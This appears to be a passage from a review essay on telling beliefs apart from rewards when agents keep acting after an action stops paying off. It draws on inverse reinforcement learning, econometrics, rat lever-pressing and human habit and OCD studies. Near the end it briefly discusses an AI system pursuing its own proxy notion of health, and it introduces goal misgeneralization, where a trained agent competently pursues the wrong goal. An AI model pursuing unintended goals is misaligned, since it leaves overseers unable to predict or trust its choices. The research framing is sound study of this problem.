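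This conclusion depends on the assumption that players care only about winning. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, assumes instead that players are perfect maximizers, and estimates how much they care about the way they win a point. Dupuy studies how much risk servers take. In the model, a player maximizes

(chance of winning the point) + (β − 1) × (chance of winning it in a rally),

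so a player with β = 1 cares only about winning, and a player with a higher β prefers to win in a rally. By Dupuy's estimates, 119 of 151 professionals prefer rallies, 76 of them by a statistically significant margin. Without this preference, players would win about 0.4 percentage points more of the points on their serve, which would add about $33,000 to their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open.

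Suppose a player has two serves. The safe one wins 52 percent of points (45 percent in rallies and 7 percent outright), and the bold one wins 54 percent (35 percent in rallies and 19 percent outright). If the player always chooses the safe serve, there are two competing explanations. The player may care only about winning the point and wrongly believe that the bold serve wins 51 percent. Or the player may know the real percentages and value winning a rally 1.3 times as much as winning outright, which makes the safe serve worth 0.655 and the bold one 0.645.

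Anderson and colleagues studied direction and Dupuy studied risk, so both could be right. But their assumptions largely determined which kind of explanation they found. Dupuy supports the assumption about rallies with other evidence. Players talk about wanting to enjoy themselves, and top players spend about 90 percent of their practice on baseline rallies, though this may also be because rallies take more practice.

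Researchers also disagree about how far players depart from the best strategy. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, analyzed nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates matched the theory very closely, and women's somewhat less so. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) reports that college players named targets more aggressive than optimal, but that their serves were centered much closer to the optimum. Someone who relied on the stated targets would therefore have to explain a much larger mistake than the players made.

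When a rat keeps pressing a lever, the observer has to know how much it values pressing itself as well as how much it values the pellets. Assuming that pressing has no intrinsic value presupposes that the rat persists because it believes pressing still works. Rational expectations presupposes the opposite answer, because a rat that knows the lever no longer delivers food must be pressing for its own sake. Measuring how much the rat presses before it ever gets food would help, but the rat may come to like pressing during training.

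### Learning false beliefs from several tasks

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine used tasks with known rewards to estimate people's mistaken beliefs about how their actions work. With those estimates, they could infer what the same people wanted in other tasks.

Reddy and colleagues' algorithm, *inverse soft Q-learning*, uses the softmax equations from the theorems on policies. It keeps the known rewards fixed and adjusts the agent's beliefs about transitions to fit the behavior, whereas the usual method keeps the real transition probabilities fixed and adjusts the rewards. The algorithm searches for beliefs and action values that make the observed actions as likely as possible, with a penalty when the action values don't follow from the beliefs and rewards.

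One task is not enough to identify a person's beliefs, because someone who always heads for the same target could believe that every action leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore used tasks with different goals and assumed that the person's beliefs were the same in all of them. In some experiments, they also assumed that people might mix up which action produced which result but would not expect a result that no available action could produce.

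They first tested the algorithm on simulated users whose beliefs they knew. Some had to reach one of 49 squares in a grid but had the direction buttons scrambled. The algorithm estimated their beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks increased. Another user steered a moving point as if inertia didn't exist, and the algorithm recovered this belief.

Reddy and colleagues then tried to infer rewards from the behavior of users with scrambled buttons. A standard method failed when it assumed the users' beliefs were correct, but it recovered accurate rewards when given the estimated beliefs. Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than estimating beliefs first and then rewards. They say in a footnote that their own algorithm can in principle work with unknown rewards, but that the users' actual beliefs are then usually too difficult to learn.

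Reddy and colleagues also tested 12 people on *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and their estimated beliefs matched a slower version of the game. The researchers then had the computer replace each player's action with one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

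This shows that the estimated beliefs were useful, but it is weaker evidence that the players held them. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 percent, which could benefit a player who understood the physics but reacted too slowly. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people who know exactly how a system works may still plan with a simpler model because the full one is too demanding.

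The algorithm assumes that beliefs stay the same throughout the observations. This may be true of an agent whose pellets drop into a closed store, but not of one that is gradually discovering that its lever no longer works. Tasks with known rewards are also hard to find for a lever-presser. The experimenter can reward the rat with water instead of pellets, but a rat that likes pressing the lever will still like it when the reward is water.

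### Estimating both at once

Later work in econometrics allows the rewards to be unknown and the beliefs to be wrong. An, Hu and Xiao (2021) study people who make a series of decisions and whose transition beliefs may be wrong. Kristensen and Zhu's *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that variation in choice probabilities reveals both preferences and beliefs under certain *exclusion restrictions*, which are assumptions that some factor affects one unknown without affecting another. The test that made pressing more burdensome at several pellet values relied on this kind of assumption, because hunger had to change the worth of a pellet without changing the agent's beliefs or its liking for pressing.

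Such a restriction can hold even when the action no longer works, because it doesn't limit how false the agent's belief can be. But the observer still needs a reason from outside the data to believe that hunger leaves the rat's liking for pressing unchanged.

Kristensen and Zhu study people who don't know exactly what their options are worth and find it costly to learn more. Such a person is *rationally inattentive* if they choose what to learn by weighing its benefit against its cost. In the model, the probability of choosing option j is

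P(j) = P₀(j) exp(v(j)/λ) / Σ P₀(k) exp(v(k)/λ),

where v(j) is the option's real worth, λ is the cost of information and P₀(j) is the person's average probability of choosing j, given their prior. The sum runs over all options.

Kristensen and Zhu show that with enough variation in the data, researchers can recover the parts of the model that depend on observed characteristics, even if they don't know the prior and it may be wrong. Researchers can also recover the prior if people don't differ in ways that the data leave unobserved. Otherwise, they have to assume that the prior is not too far from the truth, and an agent who is confident that a broken lever still works violates this assumption.

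Even without hidden differences, an agent that always presses may provide too little variation to estimate both its beliefs and its rewards. Suppose an agent has to decide once whether to press a lever. Pressing gains 4 if the lever works and loses 1 if it is dead, and each bit of information the agent acquires reduces its payoff by about 1.4 (λ = 2). An agent that thinks the lever is equally likely to work or be dead would lose 1.4 by finding out for certain, and the answer would save it only 0.5 on average. In this model, every agent that gives the lever more than about a 43 percent chance of working presses without checking. The observer can't tell a prior of 0.5 from one of 0.99, or either of them from a liking for pressing. Kristensen and Zhu's model also covers single choices, whereas an agent that presses repeatedly can learn something each time no pellet comes, without a separate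 check.

### Observing the agent in two environments

Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's behavior in two sufficiently different environments determines its rewards up to a constant. Their proof assumes that the agent's policy is optimal in each environment, so the agent must know that the environment has changed and how. This amounts to assuming rational expectations in both environments.

For our rat, let r be the reward for pressing and f the reward for eating, with waiting at an empty dish worth 0. While the lever works, the rat's behavior shows that

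r + 0.45f = 3.5.

If the rat knew the lever was broken, it would press 27 percent of the time, which gives r = −1 and therefore f = 10. But it hasn't noticed the break and still presses 93 percent of the time. An observer who assumes it has noticed will conclude that r = 2.6 and f = 2. If the rat instead thinks a press works one time in five, it presses 67 percent of the time, and the same observer will conclude that r = 0.7 and f = 6.2. The observer therefore mistakes a partly outdated belief for a mild liking for pressing.

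The experimenter can avoid this mistake by giving the rat time to learn two environments before disconnecting the lever. Suppose the lever works half the time in one period and a quarter of the time in another. The rat's behavior in the second period shows that r + 0.225f = 1.25. Subtracting this from the first equation gives 0.225f = 2.25, so f = 10 and r = −1. If the experimenter then makes the lever work half the time again and later disconnects it, pressing at 93 percent implies that the rat still believes a press works half the time.

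The two periods have to be quite different. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour that the difference between the environments limits how accurately researchers can estimate rewards from finite data. If the lever worked 45 percent of the time in the second period instead of 25 percent, an error of 0.1 in one equation would change the estimate of f by 2.2 instead of 0.4.

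This design allows for a false belief after the break and for the rat having liked or disliked pressing before it, but it assumes that the rat's rewards stay the same after the measurements. If the rat came to value pressing at 2.6 and then noticed that the lever no longer worked, it would also press 93 percent of the time. Repeating the measurements shortly before the break would reveal a gradual change up to that point, but not a later one.

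### Predicting behavior without settling the question

Sometimes an observer only needs to predict what the agent will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well past behavior predicts an AI system's choices in a new environment. They call a system *grounded* in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the real effects. They represent these beliefs as an internal causal model and assume that the system chooses whatever this model predicts will be best.

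In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common kinds of patient, but nobody can observe which kind a patient is. Blood pressure has two levels and affects how well the treatments work. The AI is grounded, so it knows how often each treatment succeeds. A hospital then considers using it for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models fit everything that the AI has experienced but recommend different treatments for the new patients:

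| Patients | Internal model | Success with treatment 0 | Success with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Either | 40% | 60% |
| Taking the drug | A | 20% | 80% |
| Taking the drug | B | 80% | 40% |

The models can disagree because only two of the five kinds of patient have that level of blood pressure naturally. The data don't show how the other three would respond at that level, and the two models fill this gap differently.

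An observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative is better under every internal model that fits the data. In the simplest case, the system has no other information about the patient and its choice doesn't affect the variable that the change fixes. The condition of Bellot and colleagues then becomes

qE > qE* + (1 − q),

where q is how often the variable already had its new value in the familiar environment. E is the average utility of the alternative in those cases, E* is the average utility of the decision to rule out, and utility runs from 0 to 1. The left side assumes the worst about the alternative wherever there are no data, and the right side assumes the best about the other decision. For the drug, q is 0.4. Treatment 1 could succeed in anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of patients and treatment 0 in 20 to 80 percent, so the observer can't rule out either.

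We can apply the condition to a lever that someone disconnects, where an unrewarded press has utility 0, waiting has utility 0.1 and a press that produces a pellet has utility 1. If the lever was already disconnected for a fraction q of the agent's training, the observer can rule out pressing only if 0.1q > 1 − q, so q must be above about 91 percent. An agent that has rarely met a disconnected lever could have almost any belief about what pressing one would do.

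This calculation assumes that the agent takes the disconnection into account. An agent that hasn't noticed the change is easier to predict, since it will carry on as before whether it presses for pellets or for the sake of pressing. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something about the lever has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data there is. Observing the agent in more environments, or telling it more about the new one, can narrow the possibilities.

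Bellot and colleagues mostly assume that the observer can see the utility the system is maximizing, so that only its internal model is unknown. Prediction is harder when the system's values are also unknown. When utility is observed in the medical example, treatment 1 can be worse than treatment 0 by at most 0.4 in the AI's view. If the AI instead pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the official measure on at least 90 percent of the patients that measure counts as healthy, the guaranteed limit rises to 0.64. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two notions are related, behavior provides no limit. The same problem arises with an agent that values pressing, because a record of its pellets omits part of what it wants.

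Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) and by van der Laan and colleagues (2026) showing that researchers can identify the effects of some changes without identifying the rewards. For example, suppose that stiffening a lever that still works reduces the reward for each press by 1. A rat that presses to eat cuts its pressing from 93 to 87 percent. A rat that enjoys pressing and gets no reward from food makes the same cut, provided that its rewards are a shaped version of the first rat's and both know how the lever works. Subtracting the same amount from both sets of rewards leaves them equivalent.

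This prediction depends somewhat on the rat's beliefs. A rat that knew its lever no longer worked and pressed it because it valued pressing would drop to 83 percent instead of 87. But an observer who couldn't tell these rats apart would still predict the effect of a stiffer lever quite well. Rawat and Rust also describe models that accurately predicted the results of field experiments. Such accuracy is good evidence about an agent's values only if other accounts of those values would have led to different predictions.

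The table lists the assumptions and how each fares when a link breaks.

| Assumption | What researchers can then learn | Does a broken link violate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs match the facts | Rewards, if they also know the reward for one action in each state | Yes, if the agent hasn't noticed the break |
| Rewards are known | Beliefs, if these have a limited form | No, but researchers must already know how much the agent values the action itself |
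| Rewards are known in several tasks, and beliefs stay the same | Beliefs, and then rewards in new tasks | Yes, if the agent is gradually learning about the break |
| Some factor changes rewards without changing beliefs or the value of the action itself | Both beliefs and rewards, in suitable models | No, though the assumption may fail for other reasons |
| People are rationally inattentive and have no hidden differences | Payoffs and the prior, if choices vary enough | Not necessarily, but an agent that always presses reveals little |
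| People are rationally inattentive and have hidden differences, but their priors are close to the truth | Payoffs and the prior, if choices vary enough | Yes, if the agent is confident that the action still works |
| The agent knows how each of two environments works | Rewards, up to a constant | Yes, if one environment has the broken link and the agent hasn't noticed; no, if both come before the break |
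| The agent is grounded in the old environment and knows what changed, and its utility is observed | Sometimes, which actions it will not take | Yes, if the agent doesn't know about the break |
| The agent knows how the working lever behaves | The effect of a higher cost, even if its rewards are ambiguous | Yes, if the lever breaks and the agent hasn't noticed |

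## Experiments on animals and people who keep responding

Psychologists usually make the outcome worthless, or break its link with the action, and see whether the animal or person keeps responding. They rarely fit beliefs and rewards to a record of behavior.

### Pressing for food the rat no longer wants

Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less for pellets that had made them ill, but this effect depends on how long rats have trained. Adams found that rats that had earned 100 pellets cut back, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing for pellets they no longer wanted. Researchers usually conclude that long training turns a goal-directed action into a habit, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*.

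The rats with long training no longer wanted those pellets, so they can't have pressed to get them. But they may have come to like pressing, or may have expected something else from it.

The effect of long training doesn't always replicate in animals, as *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes, and it has been hard to find in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 16 people for one day and 15 people for three days to press keys for snacks, then let them eat their fill of one snack. Those trained for three days were less likely to stop pressing for that snack. Between 2011 and 2016, De Wit and colleagues tried five times to show that more practice makes people's responses more habitual, and failed each time. Two of those attempts used Tricomi's task.

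In one of these experiments, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group had 6 training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that this wrist would get no more shocks. The students with more training were no more likely than the others to keep pressing the pedal that had protected that wrist.

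After the test, de Wit and colleagues asked the students how sure they had been that the signal for that wrist no longer meant a shock. This matters because a student who suspected that a shock might still come had a good reason to press. *Habits Need Time* raises a similar worry about food. People who seem to act from habit after very little training may still want the snack, even after the meal.

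### Habit as a third explanation

Calling an action a habit doesn't explain how the situation came to trigger it. In many computer models, the agent keeps a running average of the reward that has followed each action and prefers the action with the highest average. The agent doesn't record what the reward was, so if pressing has earned an average of 5, that number stays at 5 when the pellets become disgusting. It falls only after the agent presses and gets something it dislikes. This number is hard to classify as a value or a belief, because it makes the agent favor the action, as a value would, but can be out of date like a belief.

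Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, leave reward out of the rule. In their model, doing something makes the agent more likely to do it again in the same situation, whatever came of it. Each time the agent acts, the habit strength H of the chosen action moves a small fraction α of the way toward 1, and the strength of every other action moves the same fraction of the way toward 0:

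H becomes H + α(1 − H) for the chosen action

H becomes H − αH for the others.

If α is 0.01 and the rat does nothing but press, the habit strength of pressing rises from 0 to 0.63 after 100 presses and to 0.99 after 500. In these equations, disconnecting the lever or spoiling the pellets has no effect on the habit, which weakens only when the rat does something else.

In the model, habit competes for control with a separate process that plans for outcomes. At first the rat presses the lever because it wants food, and repeated pressing builds the habit. If the rat later stops wanting food, the habit may be strong enough to keep it pressing, and each further press strengthens the habit. In Perez and Dickinson's theory, by contrast, each unrewarded press weakens the habit, so the rat eventually stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food.

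Some evidence suggests that repetition alone affects choice. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* reports that people chose an action more often if they had chosen it often before, whatever its reward had been, though reward had a larger effect.

A rat may keep pressing a lever that no longer delivers food out of habit, because it values pressing for its own sake, or because it strongly believes the lever still works. Suppose the experimenter puts the lever behind a barrier that the rat has never had to climb. A rat that values pressing has a reason to climb over, and so does a hungry rat that believes the lever still works. A rat with only a habit does not, because the lever isn't there to trigger the press. If the experimenter also spoils the pellets, only the rat that values pressing still has a reason to climb, provided it knows what is on the other side.

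The standard tests have no barrier, so a rat that keeps pressing can seem to act out of habit because it values pressing, or because it hasn't noticed that the experimenter spoiled the pellets or stopped presses from delivering them.

### When food no longer depends on pressing

Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, used two such tests on rats with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They compared them with rats that had similar surgery without the damage. Both groups learned equally quickly to press a lever for pellets and ended up pressing about 15 times a minute.

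The researchers then changed the rules. For half of the rats in each group, a pellet came whenever 20 seconds passed without a press, so pressing delayed the food. Psychologists call this procedure *omission*. Each of the other rats was paired with a rat in the omission condition and received pellets whenever its partner did, so its own pressing had no effect on its food.

Within a single session, the undamaged rats learned to press less under both rules, as did the six damaged rats in the omission condition. But the six damaged rats whose food was unrelated to pressing showed no significant decline. The next day, when no food came, they still pressed unusually often.

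In *Reinforcement Learning Approaches to Instrumental Contingency Degradation in Rats*, Dutech, Coutureau and Marchand (2010) conclude that the damaged rats were not inflexible, because they could stop pressing when it made them lose food. The researchers suggest that these rats couldn't detect weak changes in contingency. If so, the rats that got food whether or not they pressed kept pressing because they hadn't noticed that pressing no longer mattered.

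The results also fit a rat that likes pressing a little. In the lever model, a rat with w = 2, v = 10 and c = 1 presses when pressing makes no difference to its food, because 2 is more than 1. If pressing lowers the chance of a pellet by 0.5, a press is worth 2 − 5 = −3, and the rat stops. So the omission test shows that the damaged rats cared more about food than about pressing, but they may still have placed some value on pressing. A liking for pressing could explain the difference between the groups only if the damage made rats like pressing more. The groups pressed equally often before the rules changed, which is some evidence against that.

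Habit could produce the same pattern if food strengthens whatever the rat has just done. When pellets came regardless of pressing, some arrived just after a press, which would keep the habit going. Under omission, a pellet never came less than 20 seconds after a press. Miller and colleagues' rule doesn't include food, so it predicts this difference only if the planning process overrides the habit under omission but not in the other condition.

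Coutureau and colleagues also considered whether the damage had changed how rats perceive the delay between a press and its pellet. They trained more rats and gradually lengthened this delay to 8 seconds. Rats with and without the damage adapted equally well, so a general problem with timing is unlikely.

In their 2010 paper, Dutech and colleagues fed each rat's sequence of presses, tray visits and pellets into two learning models. Neither reproduced the difference between the groups. A later version, described in *A reinforcement learning approach to instrumental contingency degradation in rats*, reproduced it with the same settings for both groups. The damaged rats rarely checked the food tray after pressing, so they may have learned in the normal way from different experiences. But the model learned from behavior that already differed between the groups, so its success is only modest evidence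 for this explanation.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a similar test to look for habits in people in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. They had students press keys to earn coins. During training, pressing in a given second earned coins 60 percent of the time, and not pressing never did. During the test, the rate for pressing stayed the same, but not pressing earned coins 90 percent of the time. Over three days, each student practiced one response for 24 two-minute blocks and another for 6.

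In three experiments with 50, 57 and 147 students, the students had no more trouble giving up the response they had practiced more, though they should have if practice builds habits. In the largest experiment, the share of seconds in which they responded fell from 91 percent to 40 percent for the more practiced response and 38 percent for the other. Across the main comparisons of the two responses, the data were 2.6 to 8.3 times as likely if the extra practice had no effect as if it had one.

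Some students kept pressing, and they tended to say that pressing still brought coins. Molinero and colleagues conclude that these students were pursuing coins under a mistaken belief, not pressing out of habit. This is some of the most direct evidence for the belief explanation in people, but the pressing may also have sustained the belief. Like the steady presser in the lever model, a student who never paused couldn't discover that waiting earned more, so someone who kept pressing out of habit would have kept the false belief too.

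The students may also have had habits that the test couldn't detect, because they only had to refrain from pressing and had plenty of time to think. Molinero and colleagues cite an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people who had practiced one set of responses had to switch to another. They slipped back into the old responses when they had 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but not when they had longer. This suggests that a person can have a habit that doesn't control what they do when they have enough time to think.

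### Why an unreliable past makes animals persist

Animals that were fed for only some of their responses usually keep responding longer after the food stops than animals that were fed for every response. Psychologists call this the *partial reinforcement extinction effect*. It is the best-known evidence that persistence can come from a reasonable belief that the action still works.

The breakage-aware agent in the lever model behaves this way, and we can extend its calculation to other levers. If an intact lever works with probability p, each failure multiplies the odds that the lever is broken by 1/(1 − p). A rat that starts out 99 percent sure the lever is intact puts the odds of a break at 1 to 99. The table gives the number of consecutive failures needed to make a break at least as likely as not, and the number of pellets the rat would have expected from those presses.

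| How often the lever used to work | Each failure multiplies the odds of a break by | Failures needed | Pellets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 44 | 4.4 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 90 | 4.5 |

The last column levels off because, when food is rare, the number of failures needed is roughly proportional to how rare it is. In the pigeon data that Gallistel reproduces, the birds likewise missed about the same number of rewards before they quit, however rare food had been.

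Theories in which each reward strengthens a link and each failure weakens it have trouble explaining this, because they predict that animals that fail often during training will end up with a weaker link and give up sooner.

Gallistel's change-detection account avoids this problem, but it explains the proportions better than the totals. He acknowledges that it doesn't explain why the pigeons needed to miss so many rewards before they stopped. The account has the same difficulty with the mice that soon gave up on the food hopper but kept pressing the lever. A history of unreliable rewards prolonged both behaviors, but the pressing much more. Gallistel again attributes the extra pressing to sampling.

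Gershman and colleagues' model can explain the effect slightly differently. In it, the animal attributes each new experience to a hidden cause, either one it already knows or a new one. After t experiences, a known cause that accounts for N of them has a prior probability of N/(t + α), and a new cause has α/(t + α), where α reflects how readily the animal assumes new causes. The animal then considers how well each cause fits what just happened.

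To apply this model to a lever, let α = 1 and suppose that a rat has pressed 20 times and attributes all 20 results to one cause. The rat began by treating every success rate as equally likely. For the next press, the known cause has a prior probability of 20/21 and a new cause has 1/21. The press fails. If all 20 earlier presses had worked, the probability of this failure is 1/22 under the known cause and 1/2 under a new one, so the rat attributes the failure to a new cause with probability 0.35. If only 10 of the 20 had worked, the probability of failure under the known cause is 11/22. The probability of a new cause is then 0.05, so the rat has little reason to think anything has changed.

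In a third account, *contingent sampling*, the agent recalls occasions when the most recent outcomes were the same as now and does whatever worked best on those occasions. The agent doesn't need to consider whether the lever has changed. Suppose a person goes by the last four outcomes. If a button has paid half the time at random, then in 100 presses the person will have seen about six runs of four failures, about half of them followed by a payment. When the button stops paying, those memories still favor pressing after four failures. A person whose button always paid has no memory of four failures in a row. The first time they press after such a run, the press fails, and their only relevant memory then favors stopping.

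Changing the order of the rewards could distinguish these accounts. If a button gives a reward on every second press, the person never sees four failures in a row, so under contingent sampling they should give up quickly once the rewards stop. An agent that only counts successes would persist as long as it would with a button that had rewarded half of its presses at random.

In all three accounts, the agent persists because it expects a reward, so the effect is good evidence that expectation matters, but it doesn't exclude habit. To earn 100 pellets, a rat has to press about 1,000 times if its lever works one time in ten, but only 100 times if its lever always works. Under the rule of Miller and colleagues, the rat that pressed more has the stronger habit. An experimenter can test whether habit explains the effect by matching the rats on presses instead of pellets. If the rat with the unreliable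 lever still persists longer, repetition alone can't be the reason.

### Working for food when food is free

Some of the best evidence that animals value an action comes from cases where they don't need to perform it. Many animals will press a lever that delivers food pellets even when a bowl of the same pellets is next to it, a behavior called *contrafreeloading*. According to *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage*, Jensen first described it in rats in the 1960s, and researchers have since seen it in animals as different as grizzly bears, crows and Siamese fighting fish.

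An animal that can see and eat the free food is unlikely to believe that it has to work to eat. It therefore seems to get something from working that it doesn't get from the free food, and the simplest suggestion is that it enjoys the work.

An animal that works for food when free food is available may be working for information. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* describes the *information primacy* model, in which animals work for food partly to learn about food sources they may need later. A very hungry animal should do this less, because eating now matters more to it than learning. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* cites an experiment with Mongolian gerbils that supports the model. The gerbils preferred hard-to-reach food when the food was hidden, but took the easy food when they could see both. If they had simply enjoyed the effort,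 they should still have preferred the hard-to-reach food when they could see it. However, they may enjoy searching for hidden food more than working to reach food they can see.

The goat paper also describes a *competence* theory, in which animals need to control their surroundings and success is its own reward. This resembles intrinsic value, but an animal that enjoys succeeding at the lever has no reason to press once it knows that the lever does nothing, while an animal that enjoys pressing still does.

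In contrafreeloading experiments, animals work for food even though free food is available. These experiments usually can't show whether an animal likes pressing a lever, likes succeeding, or is gathering information, because pressing still produces food. To distinguish these motives, an experimenter could disconnect the lever and leave the bowl of free food full. An animal that likes pressing should carry on, while one that likes succeeding should stop when it realizes that the lever no longer works. An animal gathering information should soon press less but come back now and then to check.

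Not all animals prefer to work for food. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, report that cats prefer free food, and *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference* reports that dogs showed no preference for working. The goat paper adds that nobody has reported contrafreeloading in wild animals. A bored animal in a cage may value having something to do, in which case its confinement would explain the pressing as much as the lever does.

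### Asking people what they believe

Experimenters can ask people whether they think their actions work, and the answers often reveal illusions of control. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* describes an experiment by Alloy and Abramson in which students could press a button to try to turn on a light that came on whether or not they pressed it. Students who weren't depressed consistently overestimated their control over the light, and mildly depressed students were more accurate.

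The illusion is stronger when the outcome is frequent. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* (Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues, 2019), people rated the effect of pressing a key from −100 (always prevents reward) to 100 (always causes it). In blocks where pressing made no difference, healthy volunteers gave an average rating of −15 when no rewards came, 0 when rewards came in 30 percent of seconds, and about 10 when they came in 60 percent.

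People may reach these false beliefs by sensible means. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* reports that people claimed control when their actions and the outcomes happened to coincide. Such coincidences are common in short experiments. If someone presses on 10 trials and waits on 10, and a light has a one-half chance of coming on in each trial regardless, there is a one-in-four chance that it will come on in at least two more pressing trials than waiting trials. To that person, pressing would then seem to raise the chance of light by at least 20 percentage points.

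Many people with obsessive-compulsive disorder wash or check repeatedly while recognizing that it is excessive. If their actions don't follow from their beliefs, a false belief can't fully explain why they repeat them.

In a 2014 study, Gillan and colleagues tested this with an earlier version of the foot-pedal task. As de Wit and colleagues describe it, people with OCD and healthy volunteers did equally well after three training trials with each signal. After another 30, the people with OCD pressed the pedal more often to avoid a shock that could no longer occur. *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* notes that the experimenters had explicitly switched the shock off, and suggests that the patients had formed a habit. But in an earlier experiment that used points instead of shocks, described in *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, people with OCD knew less than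 others about which action led to which outcome. Some of their persistence there may have come from not knowing what their actions did.

Vaghi and colleagues tested whether actions matched beliefs in 27 people with OCD and 27 healthy volunteers. In one block, participants had a 60 percent chance of a reward in each second they pressed a key and a 30 percent chance in each second they didn't. The people with OCD pressed in 53 percent of seconds and the healthy volunteers in 38 percent. Both groups gave similar ratings of how much pressing helped, so Vaghi and colleagues concluded that the patients' actions did not match what they knew.

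Molinero and colleagues object that the best strategy was to press in every second, because pressing carried no penalty and doubled the chance of a reward. At these rates, the people with OCD would have earned about 55 rewards in the two-minute block and the healthy volunteers about 50. Extra pressing when it made rewards less likely would have been much better evidence of a habit, but in that case the people with OCD pressed no more than the healthy volunteers.

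The blocks in which pressing made no difference are more informative, because Vaghi and colleagues asked people to explain their behavior. Among those who recognized that pressing had no effect, 10 of 22 people with OCD said they had kept pressing, compared with 1 of 27 healthy volunteers. Two people with OCD said they were in the habit of pressing or couldn't stop. Three pressed in case the rewards would stop if they didn't, and three wanted to check whether anything had changed. One person found pressing entertaining. These reasons sound like habit, doubt, curiosity and enjoyment, and since pressing was free, even a slight reason would have been enough to keep someone pressing.

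An experiment on confidence gives a clearer separation. In *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence* (Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues, 2017), 24 people with OCD and 25 others tried to catch particles that flew from the center of a circle to its edge. Before each particle, they placed a bucket on the edge and rated how confident they were of catching it. Most particles landed near the same place, but that place occasionally changed. The best strategy was to move the bucket a long way after a real change and hardly at all after a stray particle.

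The researchers measured how far people moved the bucket as a fraction of how far they had just missed. The average was 0.52 for people with OCD and 0.31 for the others, so people with OCD reacted more strongly to each new particle. But both groups' confidence dropped after a change and recovered similarly as they gathered evidence. People with OCD seemed to know how much they had learned without using that knowledge to place the bucket. The link between changes in confidence and changes in action was weaker in people with more severe symptoms.

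These people changed their behavior too much, whereas a persistent lever-presser changes it too little. The experiment is relevant because it shows that people's actions can fail to match their stated confidence, but this finding is not secure. *Transdiagnostic Phenotyping Reveals a Host of Metacognitive Deficits Implicated in Compulsivity* describes an online follow-up with 437 people that also linked compulsivity to a gap between confidence and action. However, *Consistency within change* notes that this gap came from unusually high confidence, not from moving the bucket too far. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* found no such gap in a different task and cites other recent studies that found none in people with OCD, though those studies were small.

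A belief that researchers don't ask about could also drive compulsions. Rigoux, Stephan and Petzschner (2024), in *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control*, use a computer model to show that compulsions can arise from a single belief, that one's efforts to prevent harm may not work. For example, a man might think a burglary through an unlocked door would be as bad as 50 trips back to the door, and be unable to tell by looking whether the lock has caught. If he thinks each attempt to lock it works 99 percent of the time, he locks it once and leaves. If he thinks each attempt works half the time, he locks it five times, because only then would another try reduce the expected harm too little to justify the trip. He repeats the action because he has too little confidence that each attempt works, and asking him whether locking the door is generally effective might not reveal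 this.

Asking people what they believe gives the experimenter evidence that doesn't come from the pressing itself. Someone who says the lever still works is more likely to be pressing because of a false belief than someone who says it no longer works. Questions about motivation can help too. *Threat reversal learning and avoidance habits in generalised anxiety disorder* describes a version of the foot-pedal task in which people also rated their urge to press. If someone feels a strong urge to press while being sure that no shock will come, that counts against a false belief, though the urge could reflect either a habit or a desire to press.

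Answering a question is also behavior, so what people say about their beliefs depends on what they want as well as on what they believe. Someone who has just pressed a useless pedal may say they expected a shock to avoid looking foolish, or because they infer from their own pressing that they must have expected one. Experimenters often ask only after the test, when the person has had time to think of a reason for pressing.

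People can also answer honestly and accurately and still press because of a small doubt. Suppose a shock would be as bad as pressing the pedal 40 times. A person who is 95 percent sure that the electrode is disconnected should press, because a 5 percent chance of a shock is as bad as two presses. A person who is 99 percent sure should not, because a 1 percent chance is only as bad as 0.4 presses. Both would tell the experimenter that they were almost certain no shock was coming.

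## Persistent behavior in trained AI agents

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new environment. The researchers trained agents to play simple video games from the screen image, then changed one feature of each game.

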